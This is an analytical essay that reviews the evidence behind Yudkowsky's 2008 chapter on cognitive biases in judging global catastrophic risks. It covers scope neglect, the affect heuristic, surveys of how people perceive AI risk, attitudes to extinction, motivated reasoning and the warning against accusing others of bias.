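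By Yudkowsky's account, people in such experiments also give a best guess before their limits, so the 43% failure rate already includes any effect of anchoring. Correcting the range separately for each error would therefore count anchoring twice. A better questioner would start with the dangerous value, asking how likely a 10-terawatt signal is to set off the explosive and what would have to be true for it to do so, before any other number has come up.

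Yudkowsky allows that some tiny probabilities are trustworthy. If a lottery's calculated odds of one in a hundred million were wrong, the ticket sellers would go broke. The expert's last answer, that 10 terawatts is impossible, deserves similar trust if it follows from a well-tested theory of what makes Substance P explode. But if the expert is relying only on thirty years without an explosion, the answer is worth no more than a flood-plain manager's belief that the last flood was as bad as floods can get.

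## Errors in weighing how much a catastrophe matters

Deciding how much to do about a possible disaster requires judging how likely it is and how bad it would be. The standard way to combine these judgements is to multiply them, so a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Someone who judged the probability perfectly would still do far too little if 8 billion deaths seemed hardly worse to them than 8 million. Better forecasting would not help, because their mistake is in how they value the outcome.

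Two biases in the 2008 catalogue, scope neglect (indifference to size) and the affect heuristic (judging by a general good or bad feeling), distort people's sense of how bad an outcome would be. The affect heuristic can also distort their sense of how likely it is.

### Scope neglect

Migrating birds sometimes mistake uncovered oil ponds for water and drown in them. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how large a tax increase they would accept to cover the ponds with nets. The groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The average amount offered per bird therefore fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent.

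Yudkowsky lists similar results. People living in four states in the American West offered just 28% more for saving all 57 of the wilderness areas there than for saving a single one. When Jonathan Baron and Joshua Greene varied the number of lives at stake by a factor of ten, the answers did not change.

A study of chlorinated drinking water by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell did find a small difference. When they raised the stated risk from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, about 600 times as much, the amount people would pay to remove it rose from $3.78 to $15.23, about four times as much. The price per death avoided therefore fell roughly 150-fold, although nearly everyone could have afforded more than $15. The unit in the chapter may be a slip, since 2.43 deaths per 1,000 would be more than a quarter of the American death rate, but the ratios do not depend on it.

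Psychologists and economists have offered three explanations:

- Valuation by prototype: the question calls up a picture of one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and people pay according to how the picture makes them feel. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds and 200,000.
- Purchase of moral satisfaction: people pay until they feel they have done their bit, and the amount that takes depends on the person, not the birds.
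- A fixed sum for a good cause: people have an amount in mind for "the environment", and any environmental question elicits it.

Yudkowsky calls valuation by prototype the most widely accepted of these explanations. All three fit the bird study, where payments barely changed. Valuation by prototype fits the water study better than the other two do, because people removing a poison from their own tap water are paying for their own safety, and they did pay more when the danger was greater. Which explanation is right matters for global risks. If people are buying moral satisfaction, a donation to any other charity may use up their willingness to help prevent a catastrophe, but if they are reacting to a mental picture, a different picture might make them more willing to help.

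### The economists' dispute

The bird study came out of a dispute over how to value the damage from the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Carson led a survey for the state to put a figure on the damage, using contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon sponsored a conference of critics of the method, and the economist Jerry Hausman edited the resulting book, which included the bird study.

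Defenders of the method found a flaw in the bird questionnaire. It also described the birds as a share of the whole population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". People who paid attention to these percentages had some reason to give similar answers. Carson argued that in most well-designed surveys people do pay more for more. Hausman was unpersuaded. When both men restated their cases in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2012, he called his article "Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless". He thought that paying somewhat more for more was too easy a test. In his view, the amounts should also add up, so that what people would pay for two things together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second if they already had the first.

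Carson's own water study shows how both men can be right, because payments rose with the risk but far less than proportionally. A sensible buyer need not pay in exact proportion, since each additional unit of a good is usually worth less than the one before. That reasoning is weaker for lives, because the two-hundredth person saved has as much to lose as the first. The bird study is therefore a poor basis for saying that people ignore size altogether. There is better evidence that their concern grows much too slowly, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

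### A logarithmic response

How slowly does it grow? David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found evidence in 1997 that people perceive deaths roughly as they perceive brightness or weight, on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale each multiplication by ten adds the same fixed amount. Suppose a person's concern equals the logarithm of the number of deaths, to base ten:

| Deaths | Concern |
|---|---|
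| 10 million | 7.0 |
| 100 million | 8.0 |
| 8 billion | 9.9 |

Ten times as many deaths raises concern by a seventh, and going from 10 million deaths to the whole of humanity, 800 times as many, raises it by about 40%. In the water study, the same kind of curve would mean that each tenfold increase in risk added about $4 to what people would pay, although two points are too few to show the curve's actual shape.

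Daniel Kahneman and colleagues interpret such results as showing that most of the emotion comes from picturing a typical victim, and a little more from the scale of the disaster. Yudkowsky argues that a brain cannot release enough neurotransmitters to feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral. That is surely true of grief, but people also budget for things they feel nothing about. A health ministry can count deaths without mourning each one, so the limit on feeling matters most when people judge a disaster without calculating its scale.

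### The affect heuristic

Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people how strongly they would support buying new safety equipment for an airport, on a scale from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, but 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives, or 147. Even saving 85% of 150 lives was more popular than saving all 150. Slovic's team had expected this, because "150 lives" sounds vaguely good, while 98% is clearly close to the maximum.

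The same effect in reverse tends to make proposals to reduce a global risk seem less valuable than they are. Cutting the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation, but a tenth of a percentage point sounds like almost nothing.

In early studies described in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, people judged motorcycles and nuclear power to be high in risk and low in benefit, and antibiotics and vaccinations to be the opposite. This pattern alone doesn't prove bias, since vaccinations really are both useful and safe. In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) ran a better test by giving people information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology. The information was chosen to have no logical bearing on the other quality, but both ratings changed. For example, reading that nuclear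 power was very useful made people think it was less dangerous. In a separate experiment, time pressure strengthened the inverse relation, as one would expect if people in a hurry rely more on feeling.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the information experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts on nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Participants rated risk and benefit from 1 to 10 before and after reading.

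| What participants read | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

The main finding held up well in the replication by Efendić and colleagues, including the part that matters most for a promising new technology, that news of benefit lowers perceived risk. Yudkowsky wrote that information lowering the perceived benefit raised the perceived risk, but the replication did not find this effect, and Efendić and colleagues think the original data don't show it either. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment.

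They also point out that neither team showed feelings to be the cause. Participants might simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) found that the inverse relation persists whether people judge risk and benefit together or separately. Its strength was related to cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind. These findings are consistent with the affect heuristic but don't establish that feelings cause the relation.

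### Yudkowsky's own case

Yoav Ganzach found that financial analysts judging unfamiliar stocks expected the "good" ones to be both safer and more profitable. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, as economic theory predicts. Yudkowsky infers that feelings will dominate judgements of future technologies, since people know little about them.

He offers himself as an example. When he first thought about the subject, he expected the most benefit from artificial intelligence, then nanotechnology, then biotechnology. He worried most about an engineered virus and less about nanotechnology, while artificial intelligence gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in detail, he still ranked the benefits in the same order, but had reversed the order of his worries. He now thought that more powerful technologies could do more good and were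 also harder to make safe.

The story relies on one man's memory of his earlier opinions, which hindsight could easily have made neater. It still illustrates a useful check: someone who ranks several technologies by benefit and by danger, and finds that one list is the reverse of the other, should ask whether they judged benefit and danger separately.

### Tests on AI

Later surveys have looked for the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit in opinions about AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 Germans to rate 15 statements each from a pool of 71 about what AI might do within ten years. People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, with a correlation of −.64. Statements rated as riskier also tended to be rated as less beneficial, with a correlation of −.52, but this second figure is weak evidence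 of bias. The statements included "AI is misused by criminals" and "AI improves our health", and an unbiased rater would also judge the first to be riskier and less useful.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the same German answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, whose correlation was only −.30. As in Ganzach's results, the inverse relation was weaker among people who knew the subject. But the experts' knowledge had not led them to Yudkowsky's conclusion. On average, they rated the prospects less risky and more useful than the public did.

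In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a small comparison of two countries, the correlation was −.50 among 60 Chinese participants and −.34 among Germans, the latter just short of statistical significance. The pattern was less clear in a much larger Chinese survey, *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026), which analysed face-to-face interviews with 6,617 adults. On average, they rated both the benefits and the risks of AI fairly high, at 4.97 and 4.50 out of 7. People who knew more about AI saw more of both, as did people who generally trusted automated technology. Surprisingly, those who saw more risk were also slightly more willing to accept AI. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* likewise reports a more favourable attitude to medical AI among people who thought it riskier.

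These results are evidence against the idea that a single good-or-bad feeling drives all these judgments, but weaker evidence than they seem. Averages can be high on both scales even if people who score higher on one tend to score lower on the other. Ding's participants answered by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, so anyone inclined to agree would score high on both. The analysis also left out people who answered "do not know" to key questions, a group in which one would expect the affect heuristic to be strongest.

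Most of this work is correlational and cannot show that hearing about AI's benefits makes people less worried. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment on how news stories describe robots that work beside people. After positive stories, participants weighed risk and benefit separately, so a large benefit could make up for a large risk. After negative stories, they no longer kept the two separate. But the experiment measured how people valued the robots overall. The closest match to Finucane's experiment would give people only good news about AI and measure how dangerous they thought it was.

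The surveys also leave unclear what people mean by "risk". Across the 71 statements, how likely the Germans thought a development was had no significant relation to how risky they thought it was. They seem to have used "risky" to mean something closer to "harmful" than to "probable". A favourable report about AI might therefore make a catastrophe seem less dreadful, less likely or both, and a single question about risk cannot distinguish these effects.

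The heuristic can also make people overestimate danger. Yudkowsky's example was an enthusiast who overlooked AI's dangers because of his hopes for it. The average German in the survey rated AI as risky and slightly less than useful, and someone who feels that way may well see dangers that are not there.

### Extinction as a "separate magisterium"

Yudkowsky suspected that the largest disasters cause another error besides the failure to multiply. To him, numbers such as 500 million deaths, and especially the prospect of human extinction, seemed to trigger "a different mode of thinking" and enter a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules. He had heard people who would never dream of hurting a child say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. The same people would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris or by news that their child had cancer, though human extinction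 would also kill everyone in Paris and their own child. He thought this happens because people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves, and "the end of the world" is a phrase from myths and films.

He called this an anecdotal observation and wanted psychologists to run the missing experiments on existential risk. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reported some of the first experiments on how bad people think extinction would be. Of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that it needs to be prevented.

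Schubert and colleagues' main experiment used a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. They then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's whole future. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups answered versions of the puzzle with one feature changed.

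| Version | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to think first of the victims, so fewer of them single out extinction as uniquely bad when the catastrophe kills humans than when it kills zebras. In the sterility version, the effect fell just short of significance among the Americans. People also usually seem not to think about the distant future until somebody mentions it. Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their chief cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder of the future.

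Schubert's results are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's idea of a separate magisterium, in which deaths stop seeming bad at the scale of extinction. Schubert's participants cared so much about the deaths that they gave little weight to anything else. A direct test of Yudkowsky's claim would compare extinction with a disaster of familiar size, such as the loss of one city, but the smaller catastrophe in the puzzle already kills 80% of humanity. Some people do fit Yudkowsky's description, but they are a minority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 6% and 9% of Americans and Chinese thought extinction within a century would be good, and another 21% to 27% thought it neither good nor bad.

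The majority's answer to Parfit's puzzle is arithmetically correct for someone who counts only people now alive, because the death of 80% is four times as great a loss as the death of the remaining 20%. It is an error only if the lives of people not yet born count too, which is an ethical question. Many people change their answer when reminded to think about the future, which is some reason to call their original answer hasty. The version with an excellent future is weaker evidence, because it changes the facts as well as drawing attention to them.

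### Probability, badness and priority

Coleman and colleagues measured the two judgements separately. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. In an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, the median was 6%, so ordinary people were not obviously underestimating the probability. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American said 30%, which would be an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

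The answers also depended on whether people had anything to compare extinction with. When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments. When a different group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Like "saving 150 lives", the statement that extinction matters gives people little to compare it with.

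Someone who misjudges the probability of a catastrophe needs better data, or practice in matching confidence to results. Neither will change the mind of someone who accepts a 5% chance of extinction and still puts hospitals first. The obvious remedies for that person are to remind them what would be lost, compare extinction with a smaller disaster, or teach them to multiply probability by harm.

Coleman's team tried the last two. In one experiment, they first asked how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority, then asked the same about all of humanity. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than before. In another experiment, meant to make people take the risk more seriously, participants spent 10 to 15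 minutes learning to calculate expected value, and most passed the practice questions. Their priorities and thresholds did not change, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

Perhaps the participants did not see how to apply the method to extinction. Coleman's team also suggest that people may hold their priorities fairly firmly, whatever they believe about the odds, and may care more about relieving suffering now than about protecting the future. Someone who holds that view after thinking it through has a moral disagreement with Yudkowsky, which correcting biases will not resolve.

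## The chapter's warning against accusing others of bias

Anyone who knows about anchoring, scope neglect and overconfidence can find one of them in almost any opponent. Yudkowsky expected his readers to do this and thought it would make them reason worse. He therefore discussed confirmation bias before the research on overconfidence, and returned to the danger near the end of the chapter under the heading "A final caution".

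### Confirmation and disconfirmation

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could write down other sets of three, hear whether each one fitted, and announce the rule once they felt sure. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, hear "yes" both times and announce the wrong rule. Wason's rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Participants were usually very confident, but only 21% found the rule, and repeats of the experiment generally get similar results.

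Testing examples that one expects to fit can be sensible, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the true rule had been "even numbers increasing by two", people who guessed "numbers increasing by two" could have discovered their mistake by testing 3-5-7. The method fails in Wason's task because his rule is so broad that every set fitting the guess also fits the rule. People can discover that they are wrong only by testing a set they expect to fail, such as 1-2-3.

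Wason's participants had no stake in the answer. When people do care, they ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a welcome conclusion, but whether it forces them to believe an unwelcome one. This unequal scrutiny is disconfirmation bias. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied it with arguments about gun control and affirmative action that they took from American lobby groups and political parties. Yudkowsky, who cited an earlier version of the work, lists their six hypotheses:

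1. Prior attitude effect: people with strong feelings rate arguments for their own side as stronger, even when asked to be objective.
2. Disconfirmation bias: people put more time and effort into attacking arguments they dislike than arguments they like.
3. Confirmation bias: people who can choose their sources choose ones that agree with them.
4. Attitude polarisation: reading a balanced set of arguments makes people's views more extreme.
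5. Attitude strength effect: people with the strongest views show these biases most.
6. Sophistication effect: people who know more about politics also show them more, because they have more ammunition against unwelcome arguments.

The two experiments involved 126 and 136 students. In one task, students picked eight of sixteen arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. They were told to be even-handed, but the third who knew most about politics chose their own side's arguments 70% to 75% of the time. In another task, students rated eight arguments, four on each side, while a computer timed them. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. Almost all the thoughts students wrote down about such arguments were attacks. After rating the arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third held views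 about 27% more extreme than before.

The experiments confirmed all six hypotheses, as Yudkowsky reports, but the support for the sixth comes from small groups. Most of the comparisons by knowledge used groups of about 20 students, and the tests of polarisation used groups of about 40. The least knowledgeable third also became more extreme, by about 20%, after rating the arguments on affirmative action. Other researchers had tried many times to find polarisation and failed, which Taber and Lodge blamed on dull arguments and crude measures of opinion.

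### The steps of the warning

Yudkowsky applies the sophistication effect to his own readers. Each bias they learn about gives them another fault to look for in an argument. If they look for it only in arguments they dislike, they will find new reasons to reject those arguments but no new reasons to doubt the rest, so they will change their minds more slowly than before. He imagines a reader objecting that Taber and Lodge must suffer from confirmation bias because they confirmed all their own hypotheses. He says a reader who has learned to argue like that is worse off for having read the chapter.

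The chapter's warning goes beyond the evidence. The students in the experiments knew a lot about politics, such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto, but nobody had taught them about biases. The experiments therefore don't show whether a lesson in biases has the same effect.

He also warns that every true but unwelcome idea will seem to fit some psychological error. His own catalogue can be used against both sides of the argument about AI. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe may have watched too many films, imagined too detailed a story or been swayed by a dislike of technology. Someone who sees no danger may be swayed by a fondness for technology, have no past catastrophe to recall or be overconfident. They cannot both be right, but the catalogue has several biases that could explain either view, so finding one that fits is hardly any evidence of who is wrong.

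He advises anyone who thinks an opponent is biased to begin by refuting the opponent's factual errors. If there are none, the psychology does not matter. Estimating the yearly chance of an asteroid strike, for example, takes astronomy and the historical record, not a critic's opinion that a novel about a strike is morbid or naive. He makes a similar complaint about the journalist Joel Garreau, who seemed to consider slow growth in machine intelligence a more mature idea than very rapid growth. The speed of that growth is a technical question, so it cannot be settled by which idea seems more mature.

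Yudkowsky ends the warning by telling readers, "The one whom you must watch above all is yourself." He does this with his own withdrawn 90% forecast that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025. He says he had no business giving such a narrow range of dates for such a hard problem, and he does not blame youth or enthusiasm. He also admits that he once invented overly detailed scenarios.

He was right to withdraw the number because he had no grounds for it, even if the forecast turned out to be roughly right. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using AI systems that could hold a conversation and write software, but whether that fulfils the forecast depends on what he meant by artificial intelligence.

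Watching for one's own biases is harder because people make up their minds so quickly. Nearly all the academics took the job they had leaned towards, and Yudkowsky infers that someone who can guess what their answer will be has probably already decided. He passes on the psychologist Norman Maier's rule that a group should discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone proposes a solution.

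### When a judge's bias matters

The psychology of the people judging a risk still matters because readers often cannot check the facts. Yudkowsky compares a paper on a possible catastrophe to a "trusted system", a computer security term for a system that people rely on whether or not it deserves it. Someone who accepts a published probability trusts the scientists behind it not to have looked a little harder for mistakes when their equations gave an unwelcome answer. He saw no easy way to get honest estimates. If the mere suggestion of an existential risk were enough to stop a project, no scientist would ever suggest one.

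When a reader has to take a number on trust, the biases of the person who gave it affect how much it is worth. But anyone competent can check an argument's stated premises and steps, and a valid step remains valid whatever its author hoped to prove.

Suppose an expert says that an experiment has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, and shows no working. Let *e* be the chance that the expert's reasoning is badly wrong, and *r* the chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then

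(1 − *e*) × 0.000001 + *e* × *r*.

If *e* is 10% and *r* is 50%, the risk is about 5%, which is roughly the figure Yudkowsky thinks such statements deserve. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong, so the total would hardly change if the expert had said one in a billion.

Evidence of bias affects *e*. A reader who learns that the expert's job depends on the experiment might double *e* to 20%, which raises the risk to one in ten. Suppose instead that the expert shares the calculation and independent physicists check it. If they would catch nine out of ten serious errors and they find none, the chance of a serious error falls from 10% to about 1%, and the risk falls to about one in 180. The expert's motives then matter much less, because the reader no longer depends on the expert's word.

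A weakness of the one-in-twenty rule is that it needs *r* to be one half. That value makes sense for a question such as which of two causes of death is more common, where a guess is right half the time. But few experiments would seem to have an even chance of ending in disaster, even without an expert's assurance that they were safe. If *r* is one in a thousand, a 10% chance of error gives a risk of only about one in 10,000. A reader who discounts an expert goes back to what they would have believed without the expert, which may be that the danger is small.

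Yudkowsky's exception for lottery odds covers any probability that comes strictly from actuarial data or from a precise, well-confirmed model. Countless draws have tested the reasoning behind a lottery's odds, which makes *e* tiny. Correct arithmetic is not enough if nobody has confirmed the model, as in Kelvin's case. Yudkowsky is sure that experts who calculated a probability of one in a million have been wrong more often than one time in a million.

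Bias can also explain why people believe something that other evidence has already shown to be false. Just before the final caution, Yudkowsky answers people who ask why, if an existential risk is real, so few others are acting on it. He lists ten errors that might explain the inaction. Because this explanation assumes that the risk is real, it is not evidence that the risk is real.

### Bias or reasonable doubt

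Examining unwelcome claims more harshly is sometimes justified. A physicist is right to search harder for a mistake in plans for a perpetual motion machine than in plans for a pump, because everything known about energy implies that the machine can't work. Taber and Lodge accept that a reader could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. A carefully considered opinion may well deserve more trust than a lobby group's latest argument.

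*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) says that what people want to be true is usually also what they already believe, so most experiments cannot show which of the two sways their judgement. It describes one attempt to separate them, by Celniker and Ditto. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of an invented study, in some cases without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes affected the ratings. An evaluator can borrow part of this design by judging a survey or forecasting method before finding out whether its answer is welcome.

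### Whether knowledge makes bias worse

After 2008, the best-known support for the sophistication effect came from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They asked people to interpret a small table of results from an invented study, either of a skin cream or of gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of such a table, to which the last column here adds the percentages:

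| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share in which crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The percentages suggest that gun control reduces crime, but anyone who just compares 223 with 107 will conclude that it increases crime. Kahan and colleagues varied which answer was correct, so that it only sometimes suited a participant's politics. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the table was about skin cream or when the correct answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. As a result, the most numerate people disagreed most along political lines.

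Later attempts to repeat this have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. The failures are not always clear-cut. One of the six is *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), in which Connor, Sullivan and colleagues said they had reproduced the effect among 746 Western Europeans but had not found more polarisation among the highly numerate. In a 2018 exchange on Andrew Gelman's blog, Kahan complained that people were announcing failed replications based on studies that were far too small or too different from his.

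Stagnaro and colleagues addressed that complaint by testing 2,355 people from a representative American panel, twice as many as in the original study. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was suitable. Across five political topics, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. But being good with numbers helped them just as much when the correct answer didn't suit their politics. On gun control, the original topic, political bias was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half, though the difference between the halves was not quite statistically significant.

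McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, also found political bias unrelated to numeracy, in three studies with a total of 2,799 people. When the data suited their views, people reached the right conclusion more often, but through faulty reasoning. That may be why numerical skill makes little difference, since even a bad argument is enough to defend a conclusion someone likes. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* likewise reports that numeracy did not change how much people's attitudes biased their judgements, although more numerate people made smaller errors overall.

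Research on cognitive reflection is more divided. Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, had 504 people in Britain rate news messages and found that more reflective people were, if anything, slightly less biased on political topics. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Reflection and Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports that more reflective people were more biased, but only about "hard" news on policy, not sensational stories. Arguments about global risks are more like hard news, so the sophistication effect may still apply to them. Overall, though, the evidence now goes against a general rule that cleverer or better-informed people are more biased. Yudkowsky treated that rule as more secure than it was. His advice to scrutinise both sides equally does not depend on it, because studies keep finding the bias and ability does not reliably remove it.

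### The bias blind spot

There is better evidence that people notice bias mainly in others. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found the same for many of the classic biases that Tversky and Kahneman's followers study. People with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot, and people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

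The *New Yorker* reported this work under the title "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* objects that West and colleagues had said nearly the opposite, that most cognitive biases are weaker in people of higher ability. The blind spot was the exception, but that finding is uncertain. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) points out that the 2012 study relied on self-reported test scores, and that a later study of different biases found no such pattern.

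Mandel and colleagues also tested why the blind spot appears, in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the first experiment, participants rated the average participant's disconfirmation bias at 4.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, and their own at 4.47. For confirmation bias, the ratings were 4.80 and 4.16. Participants had just read in the questionnaire that people in general have these biases, and they may have believed this about others without applying it to themselves. This explanation fitted the results best. Readers of the 2008 chapter are in a similar position, since they learn how people in general go wrong and must decide whether that includes them.

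### Training

The available tests suggest that training people about biases improves their judgement, which is evidence against the idea that learning about biases usually does harm. In 2015 the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested a computer game and an instructional video on six biases, including confirmation bias, anchoring and the blind spot. The game, which gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes, reduced bias by roughly a third immediately and by about a quarter two months later. The video helped less. In a later test by some of the same researchers, graduate students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch *Challenger*, without knowing it was connected to the training. Those who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the inferior option that confirmed their first hypothesis.

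Training is less promising when people care about the answer. Statistical training did not reduce political bias in the studies by McKenna and Dunning. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which people became somewhat less biased when they received feedback about their own bias or rewards for accuracy. People seem to benefit most from seeing their own errors, which a book chapter cannot show them. None of these studies measured whether trained people use their knowledge against opponents but not on themselves, which was what worried Yudkowsky most.

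### Naming the wrong step

Yudkowsky thought heuristics and biases were harder to abuse than psychoanalysis. Someone who accuses an opponent of the conjunction fallacy will naturally go on to list the details that make the opponent's story improbable, and the opponent can then defend each one. This suggests that in arguments about AI, including Yudkowsky's own, a charge of bias is useful when it identifies the specific step that is wrong.

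| Charge | What the accuser should be able to name |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | The number the estimate started from, and the estimate one reaches without it |
| Conjunction fallacy | The details that the conclusion depends on, and how likely each is given the others |
| Overconfidence | A record of similar forecasts that failed, or a possibility that the forecast leaves out |
| Scope neglect | Two harms of very different size that got almost the same weight |
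| Disconfirmation bias | An objection that the person raised against an unwelcome argument but not against a welcome one with the same flaw |

John Perry's criticism of Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age met this standard. Perry identified Kelvin's assumption that the Earth's interior was rigid and worked out what would follow without it. Kelvin had probably grown too sure of himself, but saying so would not have helped anyone work out the age of the Earth.

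Sometimes an expert gives only a number, without any reasoning a critic could check for errors. Suspicion of bias is then a good reason to ask how the expert reached the number, and to rely on it less until the expert explains.

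## How the companion chapter explained why AI danger would be misjudged

Yudkowsky thought people were unusually likely to misjudge AI. In the companion chapter, he argues that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but someone might well press it if they were sure it did something else. He spends much of the chapter explaining how the builders of a powerful AI could be sure of what it would do and still be wrong.

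Yudkowsky starts from the field's poor reputation. AI researchers had often made grand promises and failed to keep them, and most observers concluded that AI is hard. He agrees, but points out that making a star from hydrogen is hard too, and astronomers have no reputation for promising to make stars and failing. He infers that people find it unusually easy to believe they understand AI when they don't. Incentives could also explain some of this history, since nobody offered astronomers grants to build a star, while AI researchers who promised a thinking machine could hope for funding and press coverage.

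Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect the general biases to be strong in judgments about AI. Experiments have found that many of them grow when people are hurried, distracted or short of information, and people had very little information about dangerous AI. Evaluators of AI have no historical record, like the one astronomers use for asteroid strikes, and no well-confirmed model. In January 2006, he knew of no major work on AI's global risks that he could cite. He concludes that this makes AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less".

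Someone who realises that their estimate of the chance of catastrophe rests on almost nothing should raise it if it was one in a million and lower it if it was 90%. One reader of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, took its argument to be nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's: people give each poorly understood danger a probability of about 10% by default, and worry less as they learn more.

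### Treating a machine as a person

Anthropomorphism means expecting human qualities in things that aren't human. Yudkowsky explains the habit with evolutionary biology. Suppose a trait needs ten genes working together, and each gene is found in half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 will have the whole trait, so natural selection can't build complex traits out of genes that are only fairly common. The complex machinery behind human emotions must therefore be nearly universal, which makes people similar enough to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. This method doesn't work for a mind with a different origin, and Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

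His favourite illustration is an old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked what such an alien would find attractive. If challenged, he might say that the alien would soon notice how much softer human skin is than a shell. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to prefer softness, so the artist is still assuming that it shares human tastes. Someone who expects clever machines to be kind can make the same mistake by arguing that any machine clever enough would work out for itself that it ought to be kind.

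Before the 1960s, many biologists made a similar mistake by expecting natural selection to produce results that people would find pleasant. They thought up elaborate reasons why it would, but the predictions failed because natural selection doesn't favor results for being pleasant to people. Yudkowsky recommends studying this episode, preferably with the mathematics, as practice in not putting oneself in the place of something that isn't a person.

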